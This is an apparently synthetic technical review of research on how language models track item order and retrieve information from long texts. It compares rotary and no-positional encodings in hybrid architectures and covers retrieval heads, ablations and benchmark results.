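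How a model uses ordering IDs is clearest in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* by Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025). They gave Llama 3 70B short stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. To answer what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model looks back twice:

1. While reading the story, it stores three ordering IDs at the token "beer": first character, first object and first drink. The question brings "first character" and "first object" to the last token. These match the IDs stored at "beer", and attention fetches the third ID, "first drink".
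2. The last token then searches for the token with the ID "first drink" and fetches the word "beer".

Patching supports this order of events. In one pair of stories, the original answer was coffee, the second drink in its story, and the counterfactual answer was tea, the first drink in its story. Patching the last token's vector between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to beer, the first drink in the original story, so the vector encoded the drink's position rather than the word. Patching it after layer 56 changed the answer to tea, so by then the vector encoded the word itself.

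In the boxes task, the model can likewise store "third" at the letter Q, retrieve "third" when the question mentions the ball, and then use it to find Q. Both lookups match queries with keys by their content, so a global NoPE layer can perform them at any distance. But the model must first number the items correctly, and the positional encoding could affect that step.

### A comparison of 22 released models

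Enouen and Galhotra applied the patching test to 22 instruction-tuned models. Thirteen use RoPE with the same settings in every layer, and nine vary the encoding between layers. Each model answered 1,000 questions of each of 29 types, all about lists of 20 items. The researchers group lexical and reflexive retrieval together as semantic and compute the ratio

r = positional answers / (lexical + reflexive answers).

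The table gives a selection. The percentages leave out answers that fit none of the three types and cases where the patch had no effect.

| Model | Encoding | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Same RoPE everywhere | 46.0% | 8.4% | 16.4% | 1.85 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Same RoPE everywhere | 33.0% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Same RoPE everywhere | 24.1% | 23.1% | 17.4% | 0.59 |
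| Command R7B | RoPE local, NoPE global | 21.8% | 23.8% | 17.5% | 0.53 |
| SmolLM3 3B | RoPE and NoPE layers, no windows | 18.6% | 16.1% | 21.9% | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B | RoPE with two bases | 20.9% | 19.7% | 42.5% | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 2B | RoPE local, p-RoPE global | 17.1% | 33.1% | 28.0% | 0.28 |

Every model with uniform RoPE has a ratio of at least 0.59, and every model that varies its encoding has a ratio of at most 0.53. Positional retrieval was the most common of the three types in all thirteen uniform models and in none of the other nine.

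However, the groups differ only in degree. In nine of the thirteen uniform models, lexical and reflexive answers together still outnumber positional ones. The gap between the groups is only 0.06, while the uniform models range from 0.59 to 1.85. The groups also overlap on some individual tasks, and the ratio for Gemma 4 12B is less certain because the patch had no effect in 40% of its samples.

The comparison is also confounded, because the models differ in size, training data and age. Seven of the nine models that vary their encoding are Gemma models, so it is more realistic to compare families, with four in each group. If the encoding had nothing to do with the ratio, there would be a 1 in 70 chance of all four varied families ranking below all four uniform ones. The difference is therefore probably not due to chance, but something else that the four varied families share could explain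 it.

Gemma 3 is the hardest case to explain with NoPE, since its global layers rotate every pair. Gemma 2 also combined windows with full RoPE, yet the ratio for the 27B model fell from 0.98 in Gemma 2 to 0.34 in Gemma 3. The larger global base probably isn't enough to explain the drop, because Qwen2.5 uses a base of one million in every layer and includes the three models with the highest ratios. Rescaling in Gemma 3's global layers might contribute, since it makes neighbouring positions much harder to tell apart. The smaller share of global layers or the new training data might also contribute.

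In the layer scans of hybrids with both local and global layers, the last layer before the model retrieved the answer was always a global one. In Gemma 4 2B, for example, patching first had an effect at global layer 19, lexical retrieval rose sharply at global layer 24, and the answer was fully in place just after global layer 29. A list of 20 boxes takes up roughly 150 tokens, so this model's local layers, with their 512-token window, could have reached the whole list, but the look-up still seems to happen mainly in the global layers.

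### The same model with three encodings

Enouen and Galhotra ran a controlled test on 665-million-parameter models that Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had trained to study long-range retrieval in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. The first design has only global layers, with RoPE. The second alternates global layers one for one with local layers that have a 128-token window, and uses RoPE in both. The third is the same hybrid with NoPE in its global layers. Each design has a version trained at 16K tokens and another trained further at 32K.

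The patching test used 10,000 boxes prompts per model. Enouen and Galhotra also trained linear probes on the residual stream entering layer 15, the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. At each box letter, one probe had to predict the item's place in the list, from 1 to 20, and another had to predict the object in that box.

| Training length | Design | Positional | Lexical | Ratio | Place probe | Object probe |
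|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | Global RoPE only | 17.6% | 56.6% | 0.30 | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| 16K | Windows, RoPE in both | 19.4% | 46.6% | 0.40 | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| 16K | Windows, NoPE global | 10.0% | 68.6% | 0.14 | 82.7% | 99.4% |
| 32K | Global RoPE only | 15.9% | 60.6% | 0.26 | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| 32K | Windows, RoPE in both | 16.2% | 57.5% | 0.27 | 92.7% | 99.0% |
| 32K | Windows, NoPE global | 9.5% | 71.9% | 0.13 | 83.9% | 99.5% |

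Windows alone did not lower the ratio, and at 16K they raised it. Removing RoPE from the global layers as well brought the ratio to about half that of the all-RoPE model. The place probe's error rate rose from 5.2% to 17.3% at 16K, while the object probe's accuracy stayed at about 99%. The models with NoPE global layers therefore represent what is in each box as well as the others do, but represent its place less clearly.

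This is good evidence that NoPE in the global layers can cause the shift, because the architecture and training were otherwise the same. The size of the effect is less certain, because there is only one training run per design and the ratio can change a lot even when the architecture doesn't. In the hybrid with RoPE in both kinds of layer, for example, it fell from 0.40 to 0.27 during the extra training at 32K. Even the all-RoPE model already retrieves mostly by content, and its ratio of 0.30 is lower than that of all but one of the 22 released models. Enouen and Galhotra attribute this to the boxes task, which favours lexical retrieval. The experiment therefore shows a lexical model becoming more lexical, not the switch in dominant type seen across the released models.

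### Why would the global encoding affect the numbering of items?

Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the hybrid has trouble forming ordering IDs. Its RoPE layers have explicit positions but attend only to a short stretch of text. The NoPE layers, which attend to the whole text, have to infer position. With less reliable ordering IDs, the model would learn to rely more on content. If this explanation is right, the shift toward content should be stronger when the window is smaller relative to the context. They did not test this prediction, which would require training models with several window sizes.

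Some existing results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. A list of boxes is only slightly longer than the 128-token window, and the seven or so local layers below layer 15 can together carry information forward by about 900 tokens, so the RoPE layers could cover the whole list in the test. If the explanation is right, the weakness must come from what the model learned on longer training texts.

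SmolLM3 also fits this explanation poorly. Its RoPE layers have no window, so by this account it should behave like a model with uniform RoPE, but its ratio of 0.49 puts it just inside the shifted group. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because SmolLM3 is one small model with its own training data.

The causation could also be reversed. In a NoPE layer, no rotation disturbs the match between a query and a key, so retrieval by content may work better there. The model would then need ordering IDs less, and training would leave them weaker. The probe results fit this explanation equally well. They also show that a model that represents order clearly does not necessarily use it, since the probe on the all-RoPE model is right 94.8% of the time but only 17.6% of the model's answers are positional.

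### Item order without absolute position

Even in the model with NoPE global layers, the probe identified an item's place 83% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. This is compatible with the study by Puvvada and colleagues, described by Dawes and colleagues, in which probes could not recover absolute position from such hybrids. An item's place in a list is a different quantity from a token's position in a text, and a model can encode one without the other, as the 2024 filler experiment by Dai, Heinzerling and Inui showed for models with RoPE.

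A global NoPE head could number items using a small adaptation of the counting construction by Kazemnejad and colleagues. Suppose that at each box letter, the head attends equally to the start token and to every box letter so far, and ignores everything else. At the k-th letter, the start token then gets a weight of 1/(k + 1), from which an MLP can work out k, however much filler text separates the items. The changes in weight are also large enough for the MLP to detect. Between the 19th and 20th items the weight changes by 0.0024, far more than it would from one token to the next deep in a text if the head counted every token. The head has to recognize list items by their content, which NoPE heads can do. No one seems to have checked whether trained hybrids count this way.

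Alternatively, the probe might have detected token position rather than item order. Each item in the boxes prompts takes up about the same number of tokens, so its place in the list closely follows its token position. Even a local layer provides some information about token position near the start of a text, because the number of tokens it averages over grows until its window is full. With a 128-token window, almost the whole list falls before that point. Repeating the probe with filler of varying length before the list would settle the question, but Enouen and Galhotra do not report such a test.

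### What the shift does to retrieval

Retrieval by content may work better on long texts than retrieval by position. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained small RoPE models on two kinds of puzzle with the same structure. In one, a number specifies how many steps to go back, and in the other, a letter specifies which earlier letter to find. The models could solve the letter puzzle on much longer inputs than the number puzzle.

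Enouen and Galhotra looked for the same advantage in the three controlled designs, using RULER's 13 tasks. They also built a test with competing keys. Each text contains four keys, each paired with a seven-digit number, and the model has to give the number for one of them. A key consists of four words joined by hyphens, such as "daughter-others-prop-sudo". The four keys share between zero and three of their words, and the more they share, the more alike they are. Guessing among the four numbers would give 25%. These are the scores at 16K tokens:

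| Task | Global RoPE only | Windows, RoPE in both | Windows, NoPE global |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, all 13 tasks | 47.1 | 47.2 | 58.3 |
| Find all values of one key | 35.0 | 44.0 | 80.8 |
| Find the values of several keys | 35.0 | 38.4 | 85.7 |
| Questions about documents | 38.7 | 36.7 | 43.4 |
| Variable tracking and word counts | 16.9 | 18.5 | 17.5 |
| One key among a few others | 91.2 | 84.8 | 78.0 |
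| Competing keys, no shared words | 97.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| Competing keys, one shared word | 90.8 | 80.4 | 73.0 |
| Competing keys, two shared words | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |
| Competing keys, three shared words | 70.8 | 60.2 | 52.6 |

The hybrid with NoPE global layers was far better than the all-RoPE model at returning every matching item, and somewhat better at answering questions. It was worse at picking one key and rejecting others, even when the keys had no words in common. When the keys shared two words, it scored 27 points lower than the all-RoPE model. The overall RULER score doesn't show this weakness because most RULER tasks don't depend on telling a few similar keys apart.

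Enouen and Galhotra attribute the pattern to the shift towards semantic retrieval. Searching by content finds everything that matches the question. This helps when the model should return every match, but hurts when several keys nearly match. The explanation is plausible, but they did not measure positional and semantic retrieval in the competing-keys test.

Positional retrieval might not prevent the confusion. The question gives a key rather than a position, so the model must first find that key to learn its position, and it could confuse similar keys at that step too. Having both positional and semantic retrieval might still help. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the two point to the same item, Gemma 2 2B consistently chose it. A model with weak ordering IDs gets less help from positional retrieval.

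One RULER result also goes against the simple version of the account. In the benchmark's third multi-key task, the entire text consists of competing pairs of random identifiers, and the model must find one. Enouen and Galhotra list this task among those where the hybrid with NoPE global layers gains the most, so the number of competitors can't be causing the trouble. Perhaps random identifiers are easier to tell apart than ordinary words, or the task is hard for the other two designs for a different reason.

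The windows themselves account for part of the loss. At 32K tokens with two shared words, accuracy was 82.6% for the all-RoPE model, 57.4% with windows and 46.8% with windows and NoPE. Most of the drop thus came from adding windows, which did not shift retrieval towards content. The types of error help to explain this. In the hybrid with RoPE in both kinds of layer, about half of the wrong answers contained none of the four numbers and were mostly endless repetitions. Multiplying each model's error rate by the share of errors that gave a competing key's number shows how often it actually confused two keys:

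| Words shared, at 32K | Global RoPE only | Windows, RoPE in both | Windows, NoPE global |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 7% | 23% |
| One | 7% | 10% | 28% |
| Two | 15% | 22% | 44% |
| Three | 25% | 28% | 51% |

Counted this way, windows add a few percentage points of confusion and NoPE adds 15 to 23 more. This supports Enouen and Galhotra's claim that the hybrid with NoPE global layers is specifically weak at telling keys apart. Every design confuses keys more often when they share more words, but the hybrid's disadvantage grows only slightly. It confuses keys 20 points more often than the all-RoPE model when they share no words, and 26 points more often when they share three.

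### Hybrids with a recurrent memory

Enouen and Galhotra also used the 29 question types to test three models that combine attention with recurrent layers. These layers keep a fixed-size memory, as KDA does in Kimi K3.

| Model | Recurrent layers per attention layer | Attention layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 3 | Global, p-RoPE | 0.72 |
| RecurrentGemma 2B | 2 | Local, 2,048-token window, p-RoPE | 0.59 |
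| Granite 4.0-H 1B | 9 | Global, NoPE | 0.60 |

None of them falls in the shifted group, although two are at its edge. Granite is the most informative because all its attention layers use NoPE. If NoPE in the global layers always caused a shift towards content, Granite should have a low ratio. A recurrent memory passes through the whole text in order, so it could carry a count from one item to the next without a window limit. That would fit the idea that ordering IDs degrade when explicit position is available only within short windows.

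However, nearly half of the answers from RecurrentGemma and Granite fit none of the three types, so the ratio describes only part of what these models do. They may retrieve items in some other way, or they may be too small to do the tasks reliably. Kimi K3, a much larger model that combines recurrent layers with global NoPE layers, was not tested.

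## The heads that retrieve from far back in the text

A few percent of a model's attention heads do most of the retrieval from thousands of tokens back. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) named them retrieval heads in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. In hybrids, these heads are in the global layers, and there are two explanations for why they often work well there. One is that RoPE disturbs content matching over long distances, so global layers retrieve better without it. The other is that short local windows force the global layers to learn retrieval early in training.

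### Finding retrieval heads and switching them off

Wu and colleagues used needle tests in which the model has to copy the answer (the needle) word for word from a long text. For each token the model generated, they checked which earlier token a head attended to most. The head got a hit if that token was in the needle and matched the token being generated. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens on which it gets a hit, so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

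They averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten depths. Heads with an average of at least 0.1 counted as retrieval heads. In models from the Llama 2, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families, only 3 to 6% of heads reached this threshold, and 45 to 73% scored zero.

The heads' retrieval scores in a base model correlated above 0.8 with those in its long-context or chat version. Retrieval heads therefore form during ordinary pre-training on short texts, and later training mostly reuses them. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked these heads through training on long texts and found that their scores rose, but the top-ranked heads stayed largely the same later in training.

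To test whether models need the high-scoring heads, Wu and colleagues switched heads off. Switching off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, lowered needle scores to below 50 out of 100 in every model. Switching off random heads did much less damage. Models gave partial answers when only the strongest heads were off, and made up fluent but false ones when more were off. Switching off retrieval heads also hurt step-by-step reasoning, in which a model has to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps, but hardly affected answers that came directly from the model's memory.

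The score only detects literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score can miss heads that find a passage by its meaning, for example when the answer paraphrases the text.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, used a different method on Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters. They put the same passage at the start and end of a long document and scored each head by how much attention it gave from the later copy to the earlier one. They then let only the top-scoring heads attend to the whole text and restricted the rest to the first four tokens and a window of 8,192 tokens. Keeping 15% of the heads at full range preserved accuracy, and keeping 30% brought no further gain. With 10%, one mathematics score fell from 88.2 to 79.3. The copying score may therefore not identify all the heads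 that need a long range.

### How retrieval heads differ from induction heads

An induction head copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. A retrieval head has to use the question to find the answer, even though the words just before the answer in the text may not appear in the question.

The copying score only partly separates retrieval heads from induction heads. Once the model has produced the first token of the needle, each later token follows the same token as it did in the original text. An ordinary induction head could therefore copy the other nine tokens of a ten-token needle and score 0.9 without having found the needle. The repeated passage that Zhou and colleagues used has the same weakness, since repeated text is also the standard test for induction heads. Measuring attention just before the answer begins avoids most of this problem.

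### Four models with different rotary bases

Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, measured attention at that point. The needle was "The secret passphrase is" followed by five random characters, hidden in book text of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. A head counted as a retrieval head if the token it attended to most was in the needle in more than 10% of the tests. All the models read the same texts.

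The study tested whether a larger rotary base prevents retrieval heads from forming. It compared four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, all with 128-dimensional heads and RoPE in every layer. They also differ in attention type. In multi-head attention every head has its own keys and values, while in grouped-query attention several heads share them.

| Model | Attention type | Base | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads |
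|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Multi-head | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Grouped-query | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Multi-head | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Grouped-query | 1 million | 59 | 7.5% |

The models with larger bases did not have fewer retrieval heads, which is evidence against a larger base having a strong effect in preventing them. But comparing these four models cannot isolate the effect of the base, because no two of them differ only in their base. Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 have the same base but differ by 40 retrieval heads, eight times the difference between the two Llama models. Training data and other design choices could therefore easily hide a moderate effect of the base in either direction.

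The set of heads also depends on the method used to find them. Bayram repeated the selection with a stricter copying score. Of the heads that either method selected, both selected 47% in OLMo 2 and only 22% in Qwen2.5.

To test whether the models need these heads, Bayram set their outputs to zero on texts of up to 4,096 tokens. In OLMo 2, switching off all 87 heads reduced exact recall of the passphrase from 100% to 0%. In Qwen2.5, switching off 58 heads reduced it from 100% to 58%, so either other heads can partly take over or the detector missed some. Switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, changed nothing in either model.

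Bayram also counted retrieval heads in 45 checkpoints from OLMo 2's training. The number stayed near 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens and then rose quickly to between 300 and 449. This is hard to reconcile with the 87 heads in the finished model, so the jump may partly reflect how the detector works.

### The rotary pairs that retrieval depends on

A finer experiment bears more directly on how rotation affects retrieval. Bayram took the 30 strongest retrieval heads in OLMo 2 and set some of their 128 dimensions to zero in all 30 at once. Recall at 4,096 tokens was:

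| Dimensions removed per head | Slowest dimensions | Random dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 88.5% | 100% |
| 32 | 17.5% | 98% |
| 48 | 11.5% | 87% |
| 64 | 7% | 37.5% |

Removing the 16 fastest dimensions had no effect, and neither did removing the 16 slowest from other heads in the same layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, removing the 16 slowest from the top 30 heads reduced recall to 31%. Three other models, including Gemma 2 9B, also got worse when Bayram removed slow dimensions from half of their retrieval heads. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* had earlier provided evidence for the same conclusion, but without the comparisons with random dimensions and other heads.

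The 16 slowest dimensions in OLMo 2 probably match content, although Bayram interprets them as encoding long-range position. They form eight rotary pairs, and even the fastest pair has a wavelength of about 610,000 tokens, so it turns only 2.4 degrees over a text of 4,096 tokens. Its contribution to the attention score therefore changes by at most about 4% of its maximum, which makes it a poor measure of distance. Barbero and colleagues suspected that the slow pairs in Gemma 7B also match content. If slow pairs do match content, retrieval heads in RoPE models rely on the pairs that rotation hardly affects.

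Zhou and colleagues provide further evidence that retrieval heads can find tokens by content alone. For each retrieval head, they trained two small matrices that compress the unrotated query and key from 128 dimensions to 16. The head used these compressed vectors to choose which tokens to attend to. After some fine-tuning, the model averaged 85.5 on RULER at 64K tokens, compared with 86.2 for the original. The heads still used their full rotated queries and keys to weight the chosen tokens, so rotation may still be useful to them.

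### Locating retrieval in the global layers

Bayram's four main models all have RoPE and global attention in every layer. To study hybrids, Qiao and colleagues trained a model with only global layers and six designs that alternate global layers one for one with either local or recurrent layers. Three designs use local layers, with windows of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, and three use recurrent layers, which are Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet. They trained the models, which have 71 to 665 million parameters, on 16K-token texts. The global layers use RoPE with a base of 100,000.

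They ran two experiments on the 217-million-parameter versions to find out which layers retrieve. In the first, they restricted one kind of layer at a time to roughly the last 2,048 tokens and measured LongPPL, a perplexity that counts only tokens that are much easier to predict with the whole text than with a short piece of it. Restricting the global layers raised LongPPL sharply in every hybrid, while restricting the other layers hardly changed it. For local layers, the lack of change was inevitable, because no window was longer than 2,048 tokens. It is more informative for recurrent layers, whose memory could in principle carry information from anywhere in the text.

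In the second experiment, they hid one of eight numbers in a 16K-token text. For each layer, they trained a classifier to identify the number from that layer's output vector at the last token. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Accuracy rose almost entirely at global layers. In the Mamba-2 hybrid, for example, one global layer raised accuracy from 15.1% to 61.7%. It fell to 53.6% after the next Mamba-2 layer and rose to 78.2% after the next global one.

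### Why large windows delay retrieval

Qiao and colleagues trained the four smaller model sizes on 100 to 1,000 tokens per non-embedding parameter. The ordinary loss was almost the same for all designs at every budget, but at small budgets the hybrid with 2,048-token windows had much worse LongPPL than the others. The gap narrowed with more training, and all six hybrids approached the LongPPL of the all-global model.

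This delay has been called "Large-Window Laziness". Most of the information that helps predict the next token is nearby. If the local layers already attend to the previous 2,048 tokens, the global layers can improve predictions only a little by retrieving from further back. With a 128-token window, the model needs its global layers for everything older, so they get much more training in retrieval.

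To test this, they identified the two strongest retrieval heads at the end of training and examined them at earlier checkpoints. With 2,048-token windows, the heads' attention stayed spread out for longer, and their query and key weights settled more slowly. In separate runs of 4,000 steps, the strongest retrieval head in the 2,048-token model received little gradient until about step 1,500, later than retrieval heads in models with smaller windows. Other heads in the same model showed no such delay, so slow training in general can't explain it.

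They also used Llama 3.1 8B to estimate how much each earlier token affects a prediction. The effect fell with distance up to about 2,048 tokens and then stayed flat at a low level. They take this to mean that tokens farther back provide no usable signal for retrieval. That interpretation is probably too strong, because the hybrid with 2,048-token windows eventually learned long-range retrieval. The average effect over all predictions can be low even if a few predictions depend heavily on distant text.

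*Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) found a similar effect in hybrids of local attention and a recurrent layer called xLSTM. Shorter windows made the recurrent memory learn more, and short windows also did better in a check on hybrids with global layers. Randomly varying the window size during training worked better than a fixed size on both short and long tasks.

A short window may help a model learn retrieval during pre-training but make it harder to adapt the model to longer texts later. Liu and colleagues compared hybrids with 128-token windows and hybrids with recurrent layers, both with NoPE global layers. After training on 4K-token texts, the windowed hybrids did better on longer texts. After a further 5 billion tokens of training on 32K-token texts, they fell behind the recurrent ones. For some windowed hybrids, this further training helped no more than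 simply sharpening the attention of their NoPE layers. Enlarging the windows for the long-text stage reduced the problem.

### The case for NoPE in the global layers

The global layers do the long-range retrieval, so Qiao and colleagues argue that improving them should help more than making the other layers more powerful. They removed RoPE from the global layers of the hybrid with 128-token windows and trained three designs on about 100 billion tokens each. The table gives average scores on RULER's eight needle tasks and on 19 short-text benchmarks.

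| Model and test | Global RoPE only | 128-token windows, RoPE in both | 128-token windows, NoPE global |
|---|---|---|---|
| 217M, needles at 16K | 36.0 | 49.6 | 67.8 |
| 665M, needles at 16K | 67.1 | 65.9 | 82.3 |
| 665M, needles at 32K after further training | 62.6 | 60.2 | 70.4 |
| 217M, short texts | 38.1 | 38.0 | 37.9 |
| 665M, short texts | 40.5 | 41.3 | 41.3 |

Removing RoPE raised the average needle-retrieval score by 10 to 18 points and had almost no effect on scores for short texts. But in the same evaluation, the larger model's score for finding the most frequent words in a 16K-token text fell from 35.0 to 0.5.

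The table also shows that the designs converged less fully than LongPPL suggests. At the smaller model size, the hybrid with RoPE in both kinds of layer still scored almost 14 points higher on needle tests than the all-global model, even after training on about 1,000 tokens per parameter, the largest budget in the study. The hybrid had no such advantage at the larger model size.

Removing RoPE may help because a NoPE head can use all its dimensions to retrieve information at any distance. Each global head in these models has 64 dimensions, or 32 rotary pairs. With a base of 100,000, only six pairs turn less than 90 degrees over 16K tokens, so a RoPE head can fully rely on only 12 dimensions for retrieval at any distance in that range.

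*The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* tested the same idea on a toy problem. An attention head had to learn a set of matching queries and keys and retrieve the right value from a random selection of them. The results indicated that RoPE kept the head from using its fast dimensions well.

### Head width and the limits of the encoding

If rotation hurts retrieval by leaving too few dimensions for matching content, wider heads should help as well. Tokui and colleagues, whose 3-billion-parameter hybrid retrieved much better with wider global heads, also trained 0.6-billion-parameter models three times per design. Every global head again rotated 64 dimensions, but this time they varied the width of the values separately from that of the queries and keys:

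| Query and key width | Value width | Unrotated query and key dimensions | Average RULER score, with standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 64 | 31.3 ± 7.8 |
| 256 | 256 | 192 | 35.5 ± 3.6 |
| 512 | 512 | 448 | 41.2 ± 5.9 |
| 512 | 128 | 448 | 37.8 ± 4.2 |
| 128 | 512 | 64 | 31.3 ± 2.6 |

Widening the values alone did not help, which suggests the difficulty is finding the right token rather than carrying its content. The evidence is only moderate because scores varied a lot between runs.

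The number of retrieval heads hardly depended on head width. The models had about 7 out of 96 global heads of width 128, 8 out of 48 of width 256, and 6 out of 24 of width 512. With wider heads, retrieval heads therefore hold a larger share of the attention weights.

Tokui and colleagues also continued training on 256K-token texts with all the attention matrices frozen. The RULER average rose by 0.0, 4.0 and 7.4 points for head widths of 128, 256 and 512, compared with the model before this stage with its attention sharpened for long texts. Training the attention matrices too added only about two points at each width, so most of the extra gain from wide heads came from changes elsewhere, such as in the MLPs and embeddings.

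In these experiments, retrieval can differ by 10 to 15 points between models with exactly the same rotated dimensions. When two released models also differ in head width, as Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 do, a difference in their retrieval may therefore not be due to the encoding. Varying the number of rotated dimensions while keeping the width at 512 would separate the effects of capacity and encoding more fully.

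### Does rotation or window size matter more?

The experiments by Qiao and colleagues support both explanations because they varied window size and RoPE separately. The large-window hybrid lagged even though the global layers had the same RoPE in every model, and removing RoPE from the global layers improved performance with the window fixed at 128 tokens.

Rotation seems to have a more lasting effect than window size. The lag from large windows mostly disappeared with enough training, while the gain from NoPE was still 18 points at the largest training budget and 16 points in the larger model. NoPE can also help without any windows. Liu and colleagues found that models mixing RoPE and NoPE layers did better on long texts than RoPE-only models, even though every layer could attend to the whole text. Cohere's alternating model, in which the NoPE layers attended most to the needle, had no windows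 either.

Short windows are unlikely to explain much of the strong retrieval in Cohere's final design. Its 4,096-token window is twice as long as the one that caused the delay in Qiao and colleagues' experiments. Cohere also trained its 8-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens, or about 625 per parameter, so most of any such delay may have passed by the end of training.

NoPE may also help global layers learn retrieval sooner. Qiao and colleagues traced retrieval heads only in hybrids with RoPE, so their results don't rule this out. An experiment could test this by training hybrids with 128- and 2,048-token windows, each with and without RoPE in the global layers. If RoPE slows learning, removing it should shorten the delay in the large-window model.
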